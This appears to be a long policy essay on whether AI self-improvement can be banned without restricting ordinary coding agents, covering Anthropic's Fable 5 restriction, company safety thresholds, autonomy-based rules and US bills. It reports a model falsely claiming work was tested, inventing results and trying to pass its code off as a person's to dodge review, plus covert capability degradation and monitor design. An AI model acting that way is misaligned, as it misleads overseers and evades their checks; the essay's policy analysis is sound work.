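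Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the person's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, researchers who chose well at least a third of the time would beat Mythos Preview on average. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, though a Claude model judged the other Claude models.

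METR's own tests now include tasks that require judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

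Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks the staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and the best models averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The tasks also include graphic design, so these results are only indirect evidence about research judgement.

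### What faster engineering does to the whole

Even without good judgement, an agent can speed up research by doing the engineering. By Amdahl's law, if engineering takes up 80% of research labour and agents make it ten times faster, 100 hours of work shrink to 28 (8 of engineering and 20 of everything else), an overall speedup of about 3.6 times. Even instant engineering could not make the research more than five times faster.

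The 80% is an assumption. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one, but the ratings alone do not give the share of hours. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking agents' reports. If unreliable reports added ten hours to the 28, the speedup would fall to about 2.6 times.

The main omission is limited compute for experiments. A training run that needs a week on the available chips still takes a week, even if an agent wrote the code in ten minutes. In Cotra's simple model, algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and experiment compute, so making labour 3.6 times as fast with the same compute makes algorithmic progress √3.6, or about 1.9, times as fast. If growth in training compute contributed as much as better algorithms in the past and continues at the same pace, overall progress is about 1.45 times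 as fast. Agents can ease this limit a little by reducing the compute each experiment needs, as autoresearch did. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists the need to collect data from real-world experiments as another possible limit.

METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher, at about twice the old pace, and Cotra inferred that labour there had become roughly ten times faster. That exceeds the fivefold ceiling in the 80% example, and would require agents to speed up more than 90% of the labour. Cotra's estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, either engineering makes up more than 80% of the work or agents are already helping with some of the thinking usually counted as judgement.

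### Why partial overlap may be enough

The trials are strong evidence against the claim that commercial coding and AI research are the same capability, since an agent can currently be very good at one and poor at the other. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the commercial agent Codex failed at open-ended research in much the same way as the other agent. The gap between the two capabilities may be closing, though. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9% on RSI Bench, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, scored 29.7%.

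The weaker claim, that no rule can be enforced on one alone, requires only enough overlap in the work that agents do well, and that overlap is large. Fortune reports that Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight to improve a model on internal company data. Srikanth and colleagues saw some of their largest gains when they applied the evolved agent to the code of a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem that was not used in developing the agent. In either case, an inspector would see an agent edit code, run it and keep whatever scored better, just as an agent does when speeding up a frontier lab's training run.

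A ban on that whole loop would cover Shopify and the weather forecasters. A ban on agents that can carry out an open-ended research project would probably spare today's commercial products, because they can't do this, but it would also spare the agents that labs use for engineering. Lawmakers could instead forbid agents from choosing research questions. That rule would have little effect on software customers, but it wouldn't slow the labs much for now, because their researchers still make most of those choices.

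## Claude Fable 5: a coding agent barred from frontier AI development

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to separate the two uses when it released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable publicly available model. It restricted the model's help with building frontier models but left most other coding work unrestricted. A revised version of the restriction is still in force. It applies to Anthropic's customers but not to its own staff, who use the same underlying model in their work.

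### From hidden limits to a visible switch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the lab's safety tests of the new model, describes two versions with identical weights, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners that defend critical software. Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June with extra safeguards, because the model was unusually good at hacking and biology. When a classifier flagged a request in either field, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

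Anthropic treated frontier model development differently. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The restricted work included building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure (which spreads one training run over many chips), and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and the user would not be able to tell.

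Anthropic named three ways to do this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour by training only a small number of its weights. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model, though Anthropic says the launched version did not increase the signs of distress.

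Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It disclosed them on page 13 of a 319-page document, and the protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Developers had accused Anthropic earlier in the year of quietly making Claude Code worse, which probably made the reaction stronger.

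Anthropic walked back the policy late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Wired in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged hacking and biology requests already did. On 11 June it rewrote the passage in the system card, keeping the examples of restricted work but removing the traffic estimate.

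In a separate dispute, Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier to block the safeguard-evasion technique that had prompted the controls (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

The restriction on frontier development outlasted the suspension, but it became harder to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, presents biology and cybersecurity as the model's restricted fields and has no section on frontier development. Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* shows that the restriction still applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

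| | 9 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Since the release of Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, chip design | The same | Distributed training infrastructure, chip design, kernels for "certain non-standard chips" |
| Result in Claude's apps | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer without notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | Opus 5 answers, with a notice |
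| Result for developers using the API | The same weaker answer | A refusal with a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback | The same |
| Anthropic's account of the scale | About 0.03% of traffic | The "vast majority" of AI development unaffected | A "narrow set" of tasks |

### What the line permits and forbids

This restriction depends on the task. Fable can still do the restricted work, but a classifier decides from the request whether Fable or a weaker model will answer. Anthropic has described this sorting in most detail for cybersecurity, where a small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. The checks for Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a coding agent can trigger a switch to a weaker model by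 opening a file that its user never mentioned.

The ban can be narrow because few organisations do the tasks Anthropic gives as examples. A bank's software team has no reason to design an AI chip or spread a training run over thousands of chips. A classifier does not have to identify the customer if the task itself suggests a large AI developer.

Much of a frontier lab's work has no such distinguishing feature, so a classifier narrow enough to allow the bank's work will usually allow the lab's too. A rival could therefore use Fable 5 for much of the engineering that Anthropic's staff give to Claude, apart from the tasks closest to frontier training. Anthropic's terms of service forbid any use of Claude to develop competing models, so the classifier enforces only part of that rule.

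The line also doesn't depend on how much an agent does on its own. A student's single question about distributed training might trigger a switch, while an agent that runs hundreds of experiments on its own, as Karpathy's did, might not, since Anthropic says most AI research should be unaffected. Someone who mainly fears recursive self-improvement would probably worry more about the agent than the student.

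Even when the classifier is right, the customer gets help from a strong model. For a rough comparison, in Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Mythos 5 made the code about 70 times faster and Opus 4.8 made it about 33 times faster. Anthropic got these figures by repeating the test on fixed hardware, after finding that earlier results had depended partly on which processor each run got. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, so the gap in underlying ability may be smaller than the gap in scores.

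Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for frontier AI development requests, but still uses Opus 4.8 for hacking requests. If it keeps updating the fallback, the rule will leave rivals with a capable agent one step behind its best public model. Rivals can also buy agents from other companies.

Making the switch visible allowed some outside checking. The API's response shows which category a refusal falls under and which model answered, so an auditor could send sample requests and count the errors, which was impossible when the switch was hidden. But checking can still be awkward. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Only Anthropic can see how often the classifier flags requests across all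 its customers.

### Why a hidden rule could be narrower

Anthropic apologised but defended its initial decision to use hidden safeguards. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said hidden ones could be aimed more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests the classifier flags by mistake).

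Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explains why a hidden rule can be narrower than a visible one. Each visible switch shows users that their request triggered the rule. This helps honest customers, but it also helps rivals learn how to evade the rule. To compensate, the company has to make the rule broader, so it catches more harmless requests. Users get no such feedback from a hidden rule, so the company can limit it more closely to the work it wants to stop. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans do little.

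The technical argument is reasonable, but it ignores how secrecy harms everyone else. Once customers know that some answers are deliberately poor, they have grounds to suspect any odd answer about machine learning. Mowshowitz argues that a hidden rule affecting 0.03% of queries could leave people worried about 3% of them, and that this would be worse than an open downgrade in 0.3% of cases. The 3% and 0.3% figures are illustrative. Researchers have more at stake than most customers, because a weakened answer could spoil an experiment without anyone noticing. Understanding AI reports that critics also feared academics could no longer measure the model properly.

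After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. Its biology filter had already been too cautious at launch. The day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. In August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, though it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

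### How many flags would be right

Requests about frontier development are rare, so even a classifier with a low error rate could be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose 300 of a million requests (0.03%) are about frontier development. A classifier that catches 95% of these flags 285 and misses 15. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,700 requests, that adds about 10,000 false positives, and fewer than 3% of its flags are correct.

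In general, if *p* is the share of requests in scope, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *e* the share of the rest that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

Half the flags are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal. With the same *p* and *c*, that happens when *e* is about 0.0285%, or one mistake in every 3,500 harmless requests, which is about 1/35 of the rate in the first example.

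The 0.03% prevalence is an assumption. Anthropic's figure was an estimate of how much traffic its hidden measures would affect, which would include any requests flagged wrongly and exclude any the measures missed. The table shows how the result changes with prevalence, still assuming that the classifier catches 95% of in-scope requests.

| Share of requests in scope | Right flags if 1% of the rest are flagged | If 0.1% are flagged | If 0.01% are flagged |
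|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% | 22% |
| 0.03% | 3% | 22% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 22% | 74% | 97% |

If Anthropic's estimate is right and the hidden version of the measures affected only 0.03% of traffic, its mistakes cannot have affected more than that. Mowshowitz notes that many people on Twitter were confident the true share was much higher, but customers had no way to measure it.

For the visible version, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, reports low volumes of false positives in this category as of September 2026. Anthropic is confident enough in this to charge customers for these refusals, though it doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it refuses before any output. But the guide gives no rate, and a low volume of false positives could still outnumber the correct flags. If the classifier wrongly flagged 600 requests in a million, that would seem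 low to most people but would be about twice the 285 correct flags in the example.

Coding agents are more exposed to these errors than chatbots because one job can involve hundreds of steps. If the classifier checks each step separately, the chance of at least one false flag in a job of *n* harmless steps is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *e* is the error rate. For 200 steps, that is about 87% at an error rate of 1% and about 5.5% at 0.0285%. After a false flag in Claude's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one mistake can affect the rest of the job.

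This calculation treats mistakes as independent, but in practice they would cluster in projects that resemble frontier work, so most customers would see none and people who train models for other purposes would see many. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that Fable would fail some of these people, those working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The rule does not mention medical research, but a large medical model might need the same kind of training software as a chatbot.

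The harm from a mistaken flag depends on the consequence attached to it. On SWE-bench Pro, a test related to the bug-fixing test SWE-bench, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69%, so a customer who gets Opus 4.8 by mistake has a weaker model but can usually keep working. A law that imposed fines or investigations based on the same flags would need a much more precise classifier, or people to review each case.

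### Safety or competition

Anthropic's reasons for the rule remained in dispute after it made the switch visible. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on the day of the release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter requests about hacking and biology. He asked why AI research did not get the same open treatment. When Anthropic adopted that approach, he praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. He objected more broadly that the rule served to entrench Anthropic's lead. He also thinks AI is safer when people outside a few labs can study it and build with it.

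Willison found the talk of recursive self-improvement "pretty science-fiction" and wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the secret version strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Mowshowitz reports that after the reversal, Ball thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

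Some of Anthropic's own documents support the charge of self-interest. In the system card, the company says it is concerned about the pace of AI development, but its developer guide defines the restricted category as help with "competing AI models". Anthropic also offers vetted customers looser safeguards for the life sciences and has announced the same for cybersecurity, but the Fable 5.1 card describes no such programme for AI development. If Anthropic were worried only that other developers lack adequate safeguards, it would presumably exempt those that could show they had them.

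Anthropic gives two safety reasons for the restriction. It fears speeding up developers who build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it says it is unsure how severe that risk is. It also considers the possibility that its model could undermine research inside another frontier lab, where Anthropic could monitor it much less closely. The restriction reduces that second risk by giving other labs less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. Critics mostly overlooked this second argument, which would hold even if the other lab were as careful as Anthropic.

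Mowshowitz, who gives the fullest defense of the rule, thinks the motives may be mixed and sees nothing wrong with that, because a company may reasonably refuse to let rivals build competing models with its best product, whatever it believes about safety. He also argues that critics should have compared Fable 5 with using Opus 4.8 for every request, which was the realistic alternative because Anthropic was never going to sell Fable 5 without safeguards. Lambert quotes a company statement that more than 95% of Fable sessions at launch involved no fallback.

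A company could write this rule because it fears reckless rivals or because it fears losing customers to them, so readers can't tell from its wording which concern mattered more. The missing exemption suggests that competitive self-interest was part of the motive, but it doesn't show that the safety concern was false.

The more damaging criticism, made by Jeremy Howard, is that Anthropic's rule lets the frontier advance while widening the gap in power between Anthropic and everyone else. Anthropic says in the same system card that its staff have used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work, although it judged the model far from able to replace its researchers. Howard thinks the leading lab should abstain from using its best model this way. The rule may have slowed some rivals, but it did not prevent the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

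## Company safety thresholds: drawing the line by autonomy

Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 applies only to customers, whereas a line based on autonomy would also apply to a lab's own staff. The law would forbid only agents that run AI research on their own. An agent that works under human direction would count as a tool, whatever it was working on. A bank could keep its coding agent, and an AI lab could use the same agent to debug its training code, as long as people decided what to try and checked the results.

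Drawing the line by autonomy targets the closed loop that worries people who fear recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written thresholds for automated research into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. But those thresholds mostly measure how capable a model is or how fast research is moving, rather than how much an agent does without supervision, which is harder to define.

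### Five stages, applied to training code

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a scale of increasing autonomy, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) summarises it as five stages. The table applies each stage to the same job, making a model's training code run faster.

| Stage | How the training code gets faster | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People write all the code | An engineer finds the slow part and rewrites it | Everything |
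| 2. Chatbot help | The engineer pastes the slow part into a chatbot and copies back a suggestion | Choose the problem, run the code, test it |
| 3. Coding agent | An agent edits the code, times it and tries again until it is faster and passes the tests | Set the goal and review the finished change |
| 4. Agents directing agents | A lead agent gives data loading to one agent and kernels to another, then combines their work | Set a broader goal and review the combined result |
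| 5. Closed loop | Agents decide that the code needs changing, judge the new version and train the next model with it | Nothing that the process depends on |

Companies already sell agents that work at stages 3 and 4, so a ban that began at either stage would affect ordinary software customers. A ban that began at stage 5 would spare them, but it would also spare nearly everything that Anthropic and OpenAI have described doing. Moving from stage 4 to stage 5 may not require different software, because the stages differ in who chooses the goal and who accepts the outcome.

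Chen and colleagues offer a finer way to sort systems. They surveyed 1,250 papers and classified each by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. A system might improve its behaviour while in use, its own weights through training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", a program scores the changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Karpathy's autoresearch had a human on the loop, since a program scored each of the 700 experiments and Karpathy looked at the results afterwards.

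Nearly all the surveyed work has a human on the loop. Closed loops are rare, and Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential kind to be those in which a system rewrites its own definition of success. Banning only that kind would have almost no effect on software companies. Chen and colleagues also found that researchers had largely given up on having models correct their own reasoning unaided, because it worked badly, and had moved to outside checks such as running the code. Developers therefore sometimes reduce autonomy to get better results. However, the survey relies on published papers, so it covers work inside frontier labs only when the labs choose to publish it.

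### The 2024 red line and the company frameworks

At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line that would let an AI system improve itself or another system only with "explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A researcher who starts an agent on Friday and reads its report on Monday has arguably approved everything it did in between. Requiring "assistance" is stricter, because it would rule out a fully automated process even if someone had approved it.

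The companies' own thresholds do not depend on approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has two tests for automated AI research, and meeting either crosses the threshold.

The substitution test is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The acceleration test requires that AI capabilities overall are improving, or will soon improve, at double the rate expected without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

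Doubling the rate of AI progress means more than doubling a year's gains, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, two such years of progress happen in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the test concerns progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that labour at a lab might have to become about ten times faster before overall progress doubled, so a great deal of automation could happen before the test was met.

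Neither test measures autonomy directly. A lab whose staff approved every change could still meet the acceleration test if the work went fast enough. An agent that ran experiments for weeks without supervision but found little would meet neither.

Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to pursue ambitious security projects, assess its models' behaviour systematically, improve its attacks on its own safeguards and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats or suspicious behaviour by staff and models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company is committing to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, but Anthropic says those goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic argues that if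 careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, so it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but will not commit to them on its own.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as a category of severe risk and sets two thresholds for it. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, as indicated by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

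A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that it had not yet specified them. This commitment is the closest any of the three companies comes to a ban, but it applies only to full automation, not to the High level, which describes the kind of assistant OpenAI sells.

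OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has crossed the line. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators, and that OpenAI had not defined "superhuman research-scientist" well enough for anyone to test. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, though the trigger was a model's hacking ability, not its research ability.

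Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes the danger as the "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress" (quoted in Clymer and colleagues), which could lead to others obtaining powerful AI unsafely. One of its thresholds, similar to Anthropic's substitution test, is reached when a model can do, at comparable cost, all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. If misuse is the main worry, the natural response is to guard the model against theft, and Google's own researchers could keep using it.

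### Why Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below its threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, then its most capable model, did not cross the automated-research threshold. This was mainly because its staff had used the model extensively in their work and found it nowhere near able to replace them, especially the senior ones.

To support this, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version. Claude searched the records for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the findings and published one example from each of five groups.

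| Kind of mistake | Uses, out of 886 | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a guess as fact | 41 | The model called a software release healthy after checking for only one kind of error, then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20 |
| Reporting work as done or checked when it was not | 16 | It said it had tested a revenue report "end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the user ran it |
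| Working around a block | 9 | It tried to present its code as a person's work, to avoid a second review |
| Ignoring an instruction or a required step | 4 | It built a screenshot tool that could have disrupted the user's video meeting, though its notes described a safer method |
| Inventing details | 3 | It reported a security flaw on the basis of a test it never ran |

If the groups don't overlap, they cover 73 uses, or about 8%. That is a serious error rate for an unsupervised employee. But most of these are failures of care and honesty in engineering work, so they are weak evidence about whether Mythos 5 can choose a good research question. They are also compatible with a large speedup, provided someone catches the mistakes.

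Anthropic's examples of typical use suggest this. In one, an interpretability researcher (who studies what happens inside models) wanted to push a model's behaviour in a new direction. Mythos 5 read the existing code, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results. Anthropic picked this session because its value was near the median for research sessions.

For the acceleration test, Anthropic relied partly on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, both about equally far above the older trend. Anthropic inferred that progress had jumped once and then continued at its former pace, whereas a feedback loop should have put Mythos 5 further above the trend than Mythos Preview. This evidence is reasonable but weak, because the scores are only 2.4 points apart and each has a margin of error of about four points. Anthropic also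 cited internal measures of its research speed, most of which it has not published.

Anthropic stopped relying on its automated tests for this decision because Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one of them, a task that involved writing a compiler. In February, the company had warned that ruling out an older threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

METR briefly tested Mythos 5 before its release and found it "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR added that its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mowshowitz accepted the finding but called it "a hell of a threshold" and Anthropic's whole check "mostly a vibe check". He also saw a tension with the restriction on Fable 5, because Anthropic thought the same model useful enough for AI research to keep it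 from rivals.

Anthropic was probably right under the policy's wording, since nobody has made a serious case that Mythos 5 could replace all of its researchers. In September Anthropic judged the next version, Mythos 5.1, to be still "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". In October METR found that Anthropic was progressing nearly twice as fast as before. METR used a different baseline from the policy's, but its finding suggests that a lab can come close to meeting the acceleration test while its models are still far from passing the substitution test. A ban that copied only the substitution test would miss this acceleration.

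### Measuring autonomy and setting conditions on it

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far automation has gone and whether people are keeping up with it. They are interested in the "oversight gap", their term for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Autonomy can widen or narrow this gap. Agents produce work faster than people can review it, but they also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept.

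The most direct measure of autonomy is a permission list, which records what agents may do alone and what needs approval. For example, an agent might be free to edit and test a copy of the training code, need one reviewer's approval before a change reaches the shared version, and be barred from starting a large training run. A company could compile such a list fairly easily, and a regulator could read it. But a list shows only the rules, so Chan and colleagues would also track defects in agents' work by how closely anyone had reviewed it. They warn that companies may mean different things by "review", from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

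They also propose testing the reviewers. A company instructs an agent to sabotage an experiment or hide a flaw in code, using a copy of the company's systems where the agent can do no real damage, and counts how often the reviewers catch the attempt. If reviewers passed 60 of 100 planted flaws, their approval of other changes would be weak evidence that those changes were sound.

Clymer and colleagues, whose paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, go further and say what developers should have in place as automation grows. By the time agents do most of a lab's research and engineering, its staff should still thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and assures their safety. The lab should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. By the time agents could dramatically speed up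 progress toward catastrophic capabilities, the lab should promptly tell its government about new dangers and be secure enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing its software.

The paper has an unusual definition of "most". Agents have automated most of the work when a lab would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Suppose agents multiply a lab's output by *m*, and output is proportional to staff. Giving up the agents costs the lab a share 1 − 1/*m* of its output, and the layoffs cost it half, so the lab crosses the threshold when

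1 − 1/*m* > 1/2, which means *m* > 2.

The median respondent in Anthropic's March poll put the multiplier at about four, which would make the loss 75%. Even if that estimate is nearly double the true multiplier, Anthropic has crossed this threshold, although it judged itself well short of its own threshold. Both thresholds concern "automated AI research", so the effect of a law would depend heavily on how it defined the term.

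Crossing the paper's threshold would not forbid anything either. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they recommend conditions under which automation may go ahead.

### Whether the line would hold

The main practical problem is that autonomy is often a setting. A customer can have a coding agent ask permission before every command, or tell it to keep going until the tests pass. Chen and colleagues note that people can inspect and edit an agent's scaffold, and so can the agent. A seller required to keep its product below stage 4 would therefore have to stop customers from writing a short program that starts one agent from another. Autonomy depends on how someone uses the product on a given day, so an inspector can't determine it by examining the product.

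Long unsupervised runs are also a normal commercial use of agents. Shopify's chief executive left an agent running overnight to improve a model on company data. A limit on how many hours or steps an agent can run without approval would block his run as well as the labs' runs. A limit that applied only to AI research would affect fewer customers, but someone would have to decide which jobs count as AI research, and that brings back the problems of a task-based ban.

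Requiring approval for every step would make the line clearer, but the approvals would be less reliable. Autoresearch ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. Someone who had to approve each one would either slow the work enormously or start approving experiments without reading them.

The agent may also weaken the approval process by mislabeling its work. Anthropic required two approvals for code written by an agent and one for code written by a person. Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a person's after the user had called the work urgent, acting on a note it had saved earlier about avoiding the extra approval. A separate permission check blocked the attempt. A law that required more review for agents' work would give agents and hurried staff the same reason to mislabel it.

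Defenders of the line can reasonably reply that the law need not police every step. Logs can show who opened a change, how long they spent on it and whether they asked for corrections. They can't show whether the reviewer understood the change, but they would make it easy to spot someone who approved 200 changes in an hour. However, close monitoring costs money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, which a frontier lab can afford more easily than a small software firm.

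A rule could also require a named person to approve each training run. Labs already have sign-offs for major runs, and Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short questionnaire to these sign-offs. Staff would state whether an AI system had proposed the options and whether they had adopted its recommendation without significant changes. Staff might understate the AI's role to protect their reputations, and companies would want to keep the answers confidential. But an inspector could question the person who signed, and that person would have more reason to read about the run before approving it.

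The rule would need to apply only to training runs above a minimum size. Otherwise it would cover each of Karpathy's 700 experiments, which were tiny training runs. With a high enough minimum, it would barely affect commercial coding agents, because few of their users train large models. It would still stop agents from starting a frontier training run entirely on their own, the step that would let AI systems build their successors without human involvement. That makes the rule worthwhile for someone whose main fear is losing control of AI development. An inspector could check compliance against the lab's records of compute use.

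Drawing the line by autonomy does much less for someone who wants to slow AI research down. Agents could choose the questions, run thousands of small experiments and write the new training code, and one person could then approve the large run that used all of it. That person might have no practical way to judge the work except to ask another agent. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists among the company's goals both building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop".

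## Bills in the US Congress to ban or monitor self-improving AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their own thresholds for automated research and can rewrite them. A law would be harder to change, and members of Congress proposed several in the second half of 2026. The bills differ in whether they target what a system can do, what a developer does with it, or how fast AI improves. For a bank that uses a coding agent, the target matters more than the size of the penalties.

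| Proposal | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Systems with certain abilities | Introduced in September 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate) |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Recursive self-improvement without approval | Planned as of late September; known from a summary |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides, Harrigan) | None; it would collect information | Introduced in the House in August |
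| SAFE AI Act | Rapid growth in capabilities, among other things | Discussion draft in early December |
| Casar's narrower ban | Recursive self-improvement | An idea for the next Congress |

None of these bills is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the Sanders and Casar bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto a bill.

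### The Sanders and Casar bill: a ban on abilities

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, want to ban superintelligence permanently. They would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

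*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, defines superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The Associated Press saw the bill itself three weeks later and described a system that exceeds human ability, so the sponsors may have dropped "match".

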